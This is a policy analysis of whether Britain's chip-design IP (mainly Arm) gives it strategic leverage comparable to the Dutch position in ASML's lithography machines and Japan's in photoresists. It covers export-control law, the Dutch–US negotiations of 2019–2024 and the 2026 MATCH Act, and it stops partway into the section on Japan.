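# Chip-design intellectual property as strategic leverage, compared with lithography and chip materials

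## What gives a country leverage over chip-making, and where design fits

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that can hold many billions of transistors, the tiny switches that store and process data. No country makes advanced chips on its own. A single chip often takes more than 1,000 production steps and crosses international borders 70 times or more before it reaches a customer, according to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a survey from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

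Some of those steps have very few suppliers, and governments have started to treat them as instruments of foreign policy. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Japanese companies lead in the chemicals and silicon discs that those machines work on. Britain has little large-scale chip manufacturing. Its strongest position is in designing processors that other companies license and build, mostly through one company, Arm, of Cambridge. Whether a government could withhold Arm's designs as leverage, as it could ASML's machines, depends on how companies make chips and on who can tell the suppliers what to do.

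### One chip, from instruction set to foundry

The designer of a smartphone's main processor starts by choosing an instruction set architecture, the set of commands that the processor can execute. A program compiled for one instruction set will not run directly on another, so the choice determines which existing software the chip can run directly. The main options are Arm, x86 (which Intel and AMD use in personal computers and servers) and RISC-V, which anyone may use without a licence fee. For a phone, the designer almost always picks Arm.

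The designer then needs a processor core, the circuitry that carries out the commands. A core licence lets a company put a core designed by Arm into its own chip. An architecture licence lets it design its own core that runs the Arm instruction set, as Apple does. Cores are the best-known kind of design IP (also called core IP), which consists of ready-made designs for parts of a chip that the seller delivers as files and documents. A phone chip also contains many other licensed blocks, such as the circuits that connect the processor to memory or other chips. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence sell many of these.

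Engineers fit the blocks together with chip-design software, usually called electronic design automation (EDA) software. They use it to lay out the chip, simulate it and check it for faults before paying to manufacture it. Khan and colleagues recount that engineers drew chips by hand until the 1970s, but a chip with a billion transistors is too complex to draw that way. Synopsys and Cadence lead this market as well, alongside Siemens EDA, and American firms had 96% of it in 2019.

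The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Taiwan's TSMC is the leading one. The foundry works on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that come mostly from companies in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. It builds the chip up in layers, sometimes dozens of them, and repeats roughly the same cycle for each:

1. A deposition tool lays a thin film of material on the wafer. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, make most of these tools.
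2. Another tool coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mainly from Japanese firms.
3. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a plate carrying the circuit pattern, and so transfers the pattern to the photoresist. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines from ASML and Japan's Nikon use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML makes those machines.
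4. Etching tools, mostly American and Japanese, carve the pattern into the film underneath. The foundry then strips off the leftover photoresist, flattens the surface and starts on the next layer.

Finally another plant, often in another country, cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and seals them in protective packages.

### How large Arm's position is

Khan and colleagues put the core IP market at only $3.9 billion in 2019, or 0.9% of the value added by the whole supply chain, compared with 14.9% for the tools in chip factories. A supplier of core IP is therefore small next to its customers. But market size is a poor measure of how much those customers need core IP, since a phone chip is useless without a processor core.

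The most familiar figures for the core IP market give the United States 52% and Arm 43%. They date from 2019, according to the documentation for the *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown data project. The documentation traces nearly all of the dataset's figures to the survey by Khan and colleagues. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin's guest post for ETO, cites both market shares but dates the underlying data to around 2021. The survey lists the 43% under "Europe" because it sorts companies by the region of their headquarters. Since July 2025, ETO's *Supply Chain Explorer*, the online tool built on the dataset, has assigned each company to the home country of its ultimate parent. Under that rule, Arm should count as Japanese because the Japanese group SoftBank controls it. Britain's listed share of core IP would then nearly vanish,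 although Arm's engineering would not have moved.

Esteve (2025), in *Design IP Market Increased by All-time-high*, reported that the market grew by 20% in 2024 to $8.5 billion, of which Arm took 44% and Synopsys 23%. In 2016 Arm had 48.1% and Synopsys 13.1%. Arm's design revenue more than doubled over the period, even though its share fell. Synopsys grew faster mainly because it sells designs for the high-speed connections between chips, which data centres need in large numbers. Those designs do not replace a processor core like Arm's, so Arm's share of the whole market is a poor guide to how far anyone depends on it.

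Arm's share of particular devices is a better guide, and it varies a lot. More than 99% of the smartphones sold in the year to March 2026 used Arm processors, and customers have shipped over 350 billion Arm-based chips in all, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). Arm processors were in about a fifth of personal computers shipped, according to IT之家's *Arm 2027 财年第二财季营收 14.4 亿美元同比增长 27% 创 Q2 历史新高* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. Large cloud companies adopted Arm much later. Arm had 15% of the servers at the largest of them in 2024, according to the same article. That share had passed 50% by 2025, and Arm expects it to exceed 60% by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Arm beats second-quarter revenue estimates on AI and data-center demand* (2026). These cloud figures are Arm's own, and they exclude smaller cloud companies and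 the servers that ordinary businesses run themselves. Even so, the one-year rise is large, and much of it comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which design their own server processors around Arm technology.

All this earned Arm $4.92 billion in the year to March 2026. Royalties, which customers pay on every chip they ship, brought in $2.61 billion, and licences and other fees brought in $2.31 billion (Arm, 2026). In a change of business, Arm launched the Arm AGI CPU on 24 March 2026, with Meta as lead partner and co-developer. It is a data-centre processor and the first finished chip that Arm has sold under its own name (Arm, 2026). Arm expects commercial deliveries to begin in the first three months of 2027.

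The UK Government's *National semiconductor strategy* (2023) builds on three existing strengths: research and development, chip design and IP, and compound semiconductors, which are made of two or more elements rather than silicon alone. The government offered up to £1 billion over ten years and chose not to compete with East Asia in large-scale silicon manufacturing.

### Chokepoints and leverage

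A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that very few suppliers control and that buyers find hard to replace or work around. Leverage is a government's power to change another government's decision because it can withhold something the other needs. A country can host a chokepoint without having leverage, although people often treat the two words as synonyms.

In *Weaponized interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explained how a government can turn its country's position in a global network into leverage. Such networks tend to develop a few hubs that nearly everyone else must pass through. A state that controls a hub can watch what flows through it, which they called the panopticon effect, or shut an adversary out, which they called the chokepoint effect. They tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international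 payments. In their account, a state with a hub on its soil also needs legal authority over the companies that run it and domestic institutions capable of using that authority. The United States has had both to an unusual degree, so the argument may apply less well to a middle-sized country with one important company.

Leverage over chip-making is hard to assign to a single country because analysts tend to count chokepoints for a whole alliance. Khan and colleagues used the word for items that advanced chip production requires and that only the United States and its allies make. Core IP, design software, photoresists and lithography machines were all chokepoints for China by that definition. American firms and Arm held 95% of core IP between them, which indicates what the United States and Britain could deny China if they acted together. We can't infer from that combined share what Britain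 could do alone, or what it could do to the United States.

A government can use a chokepoint to deny technology to a rival or to win concessions, including from an ally, and the difference matters a good deal for Britain. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, made an early case for denial. They wrote that China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories but could succeed only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the equipment. If all three refused, China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future. Such a policy can work by making China's factories fall behind, even if Beijing doesn't change any of its decisions.

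To bargain with a chokepoint, a government has to name a demand, make the other side believe its threat, and resume supply once the demand is met, since otherwise the other side has no reason to give in. An ally is likely to doubt the threat, because carrying it out would damage a relationship that both sides value for other reasons. So evidence that losing an input would hurt China does not show that the country supplying it could extract concessions from Washington.

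The two uses overlap when a coalition wants to deny something to a rival, because it needs every important supplier to join and a supplier can ask for something in return. According to Khan and Flynn, the United States could not keep chipmaking equipment from China without Dutch and Japanese help. That gave the Netherlands and Japan bargaining power, even if neither ever considered cutting off the United States. This seems the more realistic route for Britain, though it works only where the coalition would fail without British participation.

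### Five questions about any chokepoint

Whether a particular chokepoint gives a particular government leverage comes down to five questions.

1. How long would replacement take? The clock runs from the day supply stops to the day the buyer has a substitute working at scale, and for a processor that includes moving the software. A buyer with large stocks, or with an alternative such as RISC-V already under development, has less to fear.
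2. Who owns the supplier? A foreign owner can move new work, staff and patents elsewhere if a government starts to use the company as a weapon. SoftBank's control of Arm raises the matter at once.
3. Whose law reaches the product? The supplier's home government may have to share control with another government, or may find that the other one has the last word.
4. Who loses more if supply stops? Arm earned about 57% of its revenue in the year to March 2026 from its five largest customers, by Arm's own account. An embargo on even one of them would hurt Arm badly. The customer might lose a whole product line, but it would probably also have far more money with which to look for a way out.
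5. Can the government that cuts off supply withstand retaliation? In its strategy the UK Government conceded that Britain has no significant share of silicon chip manufacturing and that no country can be self-sufficient. Britain buys its chips from the same economies it might want to press.

A bad answer to one of these questions can undo good answers to the rest. Even a supplier with no competitors gives its home government no leverage if a foreign government decides whom it may sell to.

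### Three terms from export law

Governments control exports mainly by requiring a licence for listed goods, software and technical information, and refusing it for some buyers. Countries' lists overlap because of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on which arms and dual-use technologies (civilian products with military uses) to control. The arrangement has no enforcement powers, so each member implements the controls through its own law and may be stricter or slower than other members.

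American law goes further than most because two of its rules apply to goods that never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software, so it can cover a chip that a foreign foundry makes with American tools. The de minimis rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American content. Washington can set that share at zero, so that any American content brings a product under the controls.

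A British supplier may therefore need permission from two governments to make a sale. Britain can block an export that the United States would allow. If Britain approves an export that the United States forbids, the company risks American penalties, and Arm is unlikely to take that risk given its American customers. So Britain has much more power to block Arm's exports than to ensure they go ahead. This gives it less to offer in a negotiation, because it cannot promise to restore supply.

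### Files, machines and chemicals

The form of the product decides how soon a cut-off hurts, and whether the supplier keeps any hold over what it has already sold.

Processor designs are files, which Arm (2026) reported in a July 2026 filing that it makes available electronically under fixed-term or perpetual licences. It accounts separately for technical support, patches and bug fixes. If Britain banned exports of these designs to a country, licensees there would keep the files they had already received but lose support and access to new cores. That loss would matter most to customers whose contracts cover a library of current and future designs. Their legal right to keep making chips would depend on their contracts and the wording of the ban, but the designs themselves would not wear out or run out. The harm would come with the next generation of products, when competitors had newer cores,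 so licensees would have time to design a core domestically or move to RISC-V.

Lin concluded that, in general, design may be harder to control over the long term than manufacturing, because software and IP are easier to transfer and use than physical equipment. Her point holds for existing designs but is weaker for those Arm has yet to produce. Phone makers and cloud companies replace their processors every year or two, so most of Arm's leverage over its customers comes from future designs.

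A lithography machine has to be physically shipped, and for as long as it runs, its buyer needs spare parts, software updates and trained engineers from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer withdraws this support, the factory gradually becomes less reliable as parts wear out, though its owner can slow the decline by taking parts from other machines or training its own staff. A government with authority over the manufacturer can therefore block both the sale of new machines and the servicing of old ones.

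A photoresist cutoff leaves a chipmaker the least time to respond. The Emerging Technology Observatory distinguishes materials, which production consumes, from tools, which last. A foundry uses up its photoresist within months and cannot store many years' supply because the chemical deteriorates, so a refusal to sell soon disrupts production. The supplier can also easily reverse the refusal by filling the next order. A consumable is therefore well suited to bargaining, at least until the buyer finds another source. A chip design is poorly suited to bargaining because the licensor cannot take back files it has delivered and can threaten only to withhold future ones.

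Arm's move into finished chips changes this a little. Customers for its AGI CPU must buy every unit from Arm, which put demand at more than $2 billion over the two financial years to March 2028. But Arm has no factory and depends on outside foundries and memory suppliers to produce the chip, so the part of its business that a government could interrupt most quickly also relies on chokepoints that other countries control. Arm has also warned investors that customers who see it as a competitor may switch to other architectures or develop their own.

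## The Netherlands and ASML's lithography machines

The Netherlands is the middle-sized country most likely to have leverage over chip-making, because ASML has no competitors in EUV lithography, whereas Arm has competitors in several of its markets. The Dutch government stopped the first sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker in 2019, and Chinese chipmakers still have neither the machines nor a substitute. Yet in early December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a law that would override Dutch decisions about ASML's older machines, despite the Dutch government's public objections.

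### Why ASML is hard to replace

No ordinary lamp gives off enough light at 13.5 nanometres, the wavelength EUV machines use, so they fire a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, hitting each droplet twice and heating it to about 220,000°C. The light source alone has more than 450,000 parts, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a 2026 study of Dutch leverage. Only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, can build it, and Cymer relies on the German laser-maker Trumpf. Because air and glass both absorb EUV light, the machine has to steer it through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. These mirrors consist of many layers, each only nanometres thick, and only the German company Zeiss makes them.

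A competitor would therefore have to reproduce ASML's suppliers as well as ASML, and would need experienced engineers. ASML stations engineers beside its customers' machines, and some of their work, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle in the light source, takes manual skill that they learn only through experience and that a rival could not get from a full set of drawings.

American research and decisions helped create ASML's monopoly. In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research, and Intel set up a consortium to continue the research. ASML had started its own work with Zeiss, and the two efforts merged in 1999. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, and became the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

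ASML still makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut, and a subsidiary in San Jose makes the tools that find defects on wafers at EUV scale. The machines also contain chips that American companies designed with American software. These American ties give the US government several legal grounds for regulating a Dutch product.

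No other way of printing very small patterns has displaced EUV in advanced production. The alternative analysts mention most often is nanoimprint, which presses the pattern onto the wafer with a physical stamp. The stamp has to carry tiny features and survive repeated use, and Canon has not solved that problem despite years of investment.

China could not yet make the most advanced lithography machines on 3 December 2026, according to *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*, an explainer from Omroep Brabant, the public broadcaster in ASML's home province. China's progress with older DUV machines suggests how far it has to go. In April, there was still no confirmation that an immersion DUV machine from the Chinese company SMEE was being used in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. (Immersion machines put a film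 of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail.) VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* reported that China made about five DUV machines a year and had imported 343 from ASML by early 2026. Slow progress in DUV doesn't prove slow progress in EUV, because a government can fund both programmes at once, but even a working EUV prototype would need considerable further development before a factory could run it day and night.

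Chinese chipmakers have got further than many people expected by exposing each layer several times on DUV machines. SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processors this way. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* say that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks that Chinese companies cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. Withholding EUV has therefore worked as denial, by making China's advanced chips scarcer and more expensive. The Dutch never offered to resume sales in exchange for anything, so they haven't used it to bargain.

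### The controls from 2019 to 2024

In 2019 Washington could not forbid the EUV sale itself because the machine contained too little American content for US law to cover it. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo therefore raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. After the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed and ASML never shipped the machine. This account comes from amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that wants American presidents to keep their discretion in such talks. A chokepoint should be most valuable to its host when another country needs the host's consent, as the United States did then. But the United States needed Dutch consent because of a percentage in an American regulation, which Washington could change on its own.

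The next round concerned DUV immersion machines, a market ASML dominates. In October 2022 the United States put controls on 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and pressed its allies to follow. President Biden raised the subject with Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Advisor, concluded a deal with the Dutch that neither side published. Japan introduced comparable controls in 2023.

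The rules that followed sort machines by overlay, the error in lining up a new pattern with the one beneath it. Overlay matters because a chipmaker that exposes a layer several times has to align every exposure, and small errors add up.

| Date | Government | Measure | ASML machines affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Stops the first EUV sale to China | EUV |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires a Dutch licence for DUV machines with overlay of 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i, NXT:2100i |
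| October 2023 | United States | Sets the de minimis share at zero for machines with overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm, if they are for advanced chip production | NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires a Dutch licence for the same 1.50–2.4 nm range | NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Uses the foreign direct product rule to control re-export from third countries | Machines outside the Netherlands |

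The zero de minimis rule let the United States require licences for two ASML models that the Dutch government had chosen not to control. The Dutch government regained authority over licensing in September 2024 by adopting the American threshold, so its licences still followed American policy. ASML told shareholders that licensing for the two models would move from the American government to the Dutch.

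Meanwhile, ASML sold as much as it could. In September 2023 the Dutch government licensed the company to keep shipping restricted machines to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines there in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of DUV immersion sales rose from 26% to 45%, by Dylan's figures. American officials objected once they learned of the shipments. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo met ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November, and the Dutch government revoked licences for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in January 2024.

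ASML continued to sell less advanced models, and Chinese companies accounted for 40% of its equipment sales in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The delay earned ASML a lot of money and let China acquire machines that it will keep even if exports are later banned.

### What former officials said about Dutch leverage

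The Netherlands may have held off the United States for a year and a half, or it may have done what the United States wanted with some slippage. To find out which, Dylan, a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials involved in the negotiations of 2022 to 2024.

The study treats ASML as a "most likely" case, meaning that a middle power without leverage here probably has none anywhere. For Dylan, leverage can come from the risk that the middle power will withhold what it controls, even if it makes no threat. This leverage is visible only where the Dutch and American governments want different things, so Dylan first asked whether the Dutch would have imposed DUV controls on the same timetable without American pressure. The answers suggested that they would not have. The Dutch had good reason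 to hold back, since China bought 70% of ASML's DUV immersion machines in 2024 and ASML spent €16 billion that year on suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union.

Part of the case for Dutch leverage is that Washington accepted losses for its own companies before it had a deal. The October 2022 controls hurt American toolmakers, Lam Research most of all. They also addressed a long-standing Dutch complaint that American deposition and etching tools were helping Chinese companies make up for the lack of EUV. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said publicly that allies wanted the United States to have "skin in the game" and called the controls a down payment. One former official told Dylan that they were a bet that the Dutch would agree fairly quickly.

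The delays support the same conclusion. The Dutch rules came five months after the deal, and ASML kept shipping for another seven months. Even the zero de minimis rule was useful to the Dutch government, which could tell China that the United States had forced it to act.

Much of this evidence looks weaker on inspection. The United States would not have accepted the cost of the October 2022 controls unless it had expected them to slow China's chipmakers. The two governments had agreed the timetable for the January 2023 deal in advance, so most of the apparent delay was planned. The extra shipments were not planned, and they stopped soon after Washington noticed them. Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink in person. The scale of the shipments had surprised the Dutch government, which could hardly use ASML as a precise instrument without knowing how much the company was selling.

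Dylan also asked why Washington had not applied the foreign direct product rule from the start. One former official said that doing so would have been very easy, and another described the rule as a "pistol on the table". Some had worried that allies would design American components out of their products and that the United States would lose its legal hold in the long run. But the main reason was that the Biden administration wanted to work with allies rather than coerce them. No former American official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

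This last finding is the most striking in the study, but the evidence for it is limited. Dylan spent only a few weeks on the research and interviews, so the sample is probably small, and the officials were describing decisions two or more years after making them. Several regretted not having moved faster, which may have affected their memories. Officials who served under Biden also have some reason to attribute their restraint to principle. The interviews are decent evidence that Dutch ownership of a chokepoint did not by itself make Washington cautious. They are weaker evidence of how Washington would have responded to a serious threat, because the Dutch never threatened to withhold anything from the United States.

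Dylan concluded that a middle power must meet three conditions. It must control something that the leading power cannot easily replace. Losing it must harm the leading power more than it harms the middle power. And the middle power must be able to withstand escalation for long enough to matter, whether in the same supply chain or in another field such as finance or security.

The Netherlands clearly meets the condition about replacement. It probably fails the other two, because stopping EUV deliveries would wreck ASML's business and invite American restrictions on the parts that ASML buys. Dylan's list has no separate condition for legal jurisdiction, although the argument depends heavily on American jurisdiction over those parts.

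If the study is right, whatever influence the Dutch had came mostly from the Biden administration's preference for cooperation. A US administration without that preference could take that influence away.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and Senate on 2 April 2026. It would bar sales of DUV immersion machines to any buyer in China. It also names five Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC) and would restrict sales and servicing at all their factories.

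The Senate version gives American officials 150 days to get allies to adopt matching controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If diplomacy fails, the Commerce Department must impose the controls itself. Baumgartner's version, filed in June for the House defence bill, allows 240 days and one extension of up to 60 days (Baumgartner, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

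Baumgartner's text leaves very little outside American jurisdiction. It covers foreign goods with any controlled American content, and foreign goods containing a chip presumed to be made with American technology, software or equipment. Every modern lithography machine contains such chips, so ASML could not escape American jurisdiction by replacing its American parts. Some of the officials in Dylan's study had worried that it might do so.

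The amendment would lift the American controls for any ally that adopts controls of its own, and restore them if the ally later weakened its rules, including through how it handles licences. The drafters seem to have had the Dutch licences of 2023 in mind.

Estimates of what ASML could lose vary widely. The company expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The lost revenue would exceed €6 billion on ASML's forecast for 2026. But the usual estimate of its servicing revenue in China is only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Dassen's figure therefore probably includes lost machine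 sales.

*ASML Aktie* (2026), a German briefing for investors, reports that JPMorgan's analysts expect ASML's revenue in 2028 to be about 10% lower than it would otherwise be. It also reports that ASML's planned output for 2027 and 2028 will not meet demand. Other customers could therefore replace some of the lost Chinese orders, though buyers who want EUV machines won't necessarily take the DUV machines that China would have bought.

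### Servicing as a lever

A ban on new sales would now come late, because CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Ending maintenance of the machines already in China would affect production there sooner. American toolmakers have had to stop servicing machines at China's advanced factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* called this a major gap in the controls.

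ASML's engineers work full time at its customers' factories. Their work matters more in China because chipmakers there, lacking EUV, expose each layer several times, which wears the machines faster and leaves less room for error. Without ASML's help, yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year.

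ChinaTalk itself doubted that the factories would stop production. ASML hires most of its field engineers in China locally, and they could keep repairing the same machines for a new employer at a higher salary. Parts would be harder to find. The laser that produces the light in a DUV machine wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. The bill left unclear whether they could still supply lasers for machines that ASML would be barred from servicing. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might replace them, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many other parts.

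Under a total ban, the Netherlands and its allies could also lose their control over the machines. While ASML maintains them, its engineers work inside the factories and its customers have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A pseudonymous industry veteran cited in the Hindustan Times article thinks that if ASML left, its machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, an aspiring lithography company in China. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study the data stored on them. So a ban would do the most damage in the first year or two and might then help China build a competitor.

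Licences for individual servicing jobs avoid some of this. A government can approve a repair at a factory that makes ordinary chips for cars, refuse one at a plant that makes AI processors, and revise its decisions as circumstances change. The newsletter *amuse on X* imagined a bargain in which the Dutch would stop servicing their most capable machines at certain advanced plants, and Washington would let them keep deciding case by case about older factories. This would offer Washington something it wants and could have quickly. But the MATCH Act would allow such a deal only if Dutch controls had the same practical effect as American ones, which would leave The Hague much less to bargain with.

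### The Dutch response

The Dutch government has resisted the bill more openly than it resisted anything in the earlier negotiations. The foreign ministry called the bill's reach into Dutch decisions "unacceptable". Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the government was focused on keeping it from passing. The next day, Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If the bill became law, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and look at countermeasures with the European Union, according to a Reuters report relayed by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

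European trade ministers backed Sjoerdsma on 30 November. He still had little hope of stopping the bill, according to Omroep Brabant's *EU steunt Nederland in strijd tegen Amerikaanse 'Anti-ASML-wet'*.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December the last committee chairman whose consent the bill needed had agreed to put it in the annual defence authorisation act. Congress had not yet released or voted on the final text, but it has passed a defence act every year for half a century. Negotiators had made one significant concession by allowing ASML to service restricted machines in China with American permission, which earlier drafts would have banned outright. Sjoerdsma rejected this on the same day. The concession may be worth little, because an agency can refuse every licence application.

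American toolmakers and trade associations were also lobbying against the bill's rigid rules, and the White House had reportedly asked for a version that spared equipment for older chips, so the concession should not be credited to fear of Dutch retaliation. The dispute so far fits Dylan's finding fairly well, and it fills one gap in the interviews because this time the Dutch objected loudly and in public. Congress has still not faced a specific threat. The vote would not settle the matter, because months of negotiation would follow before any American controls took effect, and European governments might win more from the administration then than they have from Congress.

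Prime Minister Rob Jetten came closest to a threat on 4 December. Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports that he declined to say whether the cabinet would use ASML's position as leverage, but said that the Netherlands had to be prepared for everything. Wennink, who has since left ASML, favours a milder approach. He thinks Europe should have told Washington years ago that ASML was European and off limits, without using it against anyone.

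The shortage of EUV machines might give Jetten a subtler option than an embargo, which is to slow export approvals. American chipmakers are waiting for deliveries, and some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, so delays would hurt the American companies even if the Dutch refused no machines. Washington could respond by withholding the light sources from San Diego that ASML needs to finish its EUV machines. It could also retaliate through trade, finance or defence, where the Netherlands has far less leverage. One of the former officials whom Dylan interviewed doubted that the Dutch would win such an exchange.

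## Japan's photoresists and silicon wafers

The Dutch government has never cut off a customer to win a concession, but Japan came much closer to doing so in July 2019. During a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, it tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Since November 2025 China has put similar pressure on Japan, and Japan has denied retaliating with photoresist, its most valuable chip material.

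In principle, chemicals are more useful for bargaining than machines, but South Korean companies started looking for other suppliers as soon as Japan acted and found some within three months.

### Why photoresist is hard to copy

Kodak developed photoresists in the United States in the 1950s. In 1962, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) became the first Japanese company to work on them, and JSR, Sumitomo Chemical, Fujifilm and Shin-Etsu Chemical followed. According to *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, a Mizuho Bank briefing (Murashige, 2023), the Japanese firms entered the market late but beat their competitors on quality.

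A typical photoresist contains a polymer, a solvent, a sensitiser and a chemical that releases acid. When EUV light hits the film, it knocks electrons out of the polymer. These electrons bounce around until they reach the acid-releasing chemical and trigger it. The acid then breaks bonds in the polymer, letting a developing liquid wash away the exposed area. Because the acid forms a short distance from where the light landed, the pattern blurs slightly. Manufacturers want fine detail, smooth edges and a quick response to weak light, but improving one of these tends to make another worse. Each company has found its own compromise through long experiment and keeps its formulation secret.

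Knowing a photoresist's formulation would not be enough to make it. Murashige says raw-material suppliers need a separate reaction vessel for each ingredient, because traces of another chemical can ruin a batch. They also have to produce more varieties in smaller quantities and under stricter conditions than before. Photoresist makers and their suppliers in Japan have worked together for years to manage these risks. A newcomer would have to build a similar group of suppliers, much as a competitor to ASML would.

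A new photoresist supplier would have to persuade chipmakers to switch. Factories adjust their exposure, baking and etching to suit a particular photoresist, and they run test wafers for months before using a new one in production. A single bad batch can spoil wafers worth far more than the photoresist, so chipmakers have little reason to change supplier for a lower price. Stockpiled photoresist usually keeps for only a few months to about a year.

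A new technology might weaken Japan's position more than a direct imitator could. Metal-oxide photoresists absorb EUV light better and can print finer detail. In 2021 JSR bought Inpria, the leading American developer of the liquid version. But the American toolmaker Lam Research, with ASML and the Belgian research centre IMEC, has developed a dry version that a machine deposits as a vapour. In 2023 Murashige thought it was still unclear which version would become standard.

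Silicon wafers are a weaker chokepoint for Japan than photoresist. They are also difficult to make, since they must be sliced from a nearly perfect crystal and polished almost completely flat. Shin-Etsu and another Japanese company, SUMCO, supply roughly half of the world's wafers. GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea supply most of the rest, so a Japanese embargo would cause a serious shortage, but buyers would still have other suppliers. Wafers also keep much longer than photoresist, which makes them easier to stockpile.

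### Market shares and China's own production

Estimates of Japan's share of the photoresist market range from about 70% to more than 90%, mainly because some cover every type and others only the most advanced. Four Japanese companies (JSR, TOK, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm) had 72.5% of the whole market in 2021, according to ResearchInChina figures cited by the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (2026). For EUV photoresist, Digital Today puts the combined share of three of those companies at about 90%, and the market researcher TrendForce cites a figure of 95% for Japan.

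Some reports apply the 90% figure to all photoresist, which is probably too high. The six largest makers of semiconductor photoresist together held 84.6% of the market in 2024, according to MarketPublishers, whose list of leading producers includes the American company Qnity and South Korea's Dongjin Semichem.

China's dependence also varies by type of photoresist. Each type works with light of a particular wavelength, and shorter wavelengths can print smaller features. The estimates of Chinese self-supply below come from Liberty Times, and TrendForce gives the same estimates for the two middle rows.

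| Type of photoresist | Wavelength | Typical products | China's self-supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 436 and 365 nm | Power chips and LEDs | Over 20% |
| Krypton fluoride (KrF) | 248 nm | Chips of the 110–180 nm generations | About 5% |
| Argon fluoride (ArF) | 193 nm | Chips of the 7–65 nm generations | Almost none |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | The most advanced chips | No commercial production |

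The KrF figure may be out of date. According to a later TrendForce report, Chinese companies have made most of their recent progress in i-line and KrF photoresists, but a wide gap remains in EUV. Fu Zhiwei, chairman of Xuzhou B&C Chemical, one of China's main suppliers, told the South China Morning Post in March 2026 that his company aimed to mass-produce several advanced photoresists within five years. Fu has an incentive to be optimistic, but even on his timetable Chinese chipmakers would depend on Japan for years.

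ArF photoresist matters most here because Chinese chipmakers need it for each of the repeated DUV exposures they use in place of EUV. Export controls on EUV have therefore made China more dependent on a chemical it buys almost entirely from Japan.

### Japan's reasons for acting against South Korea

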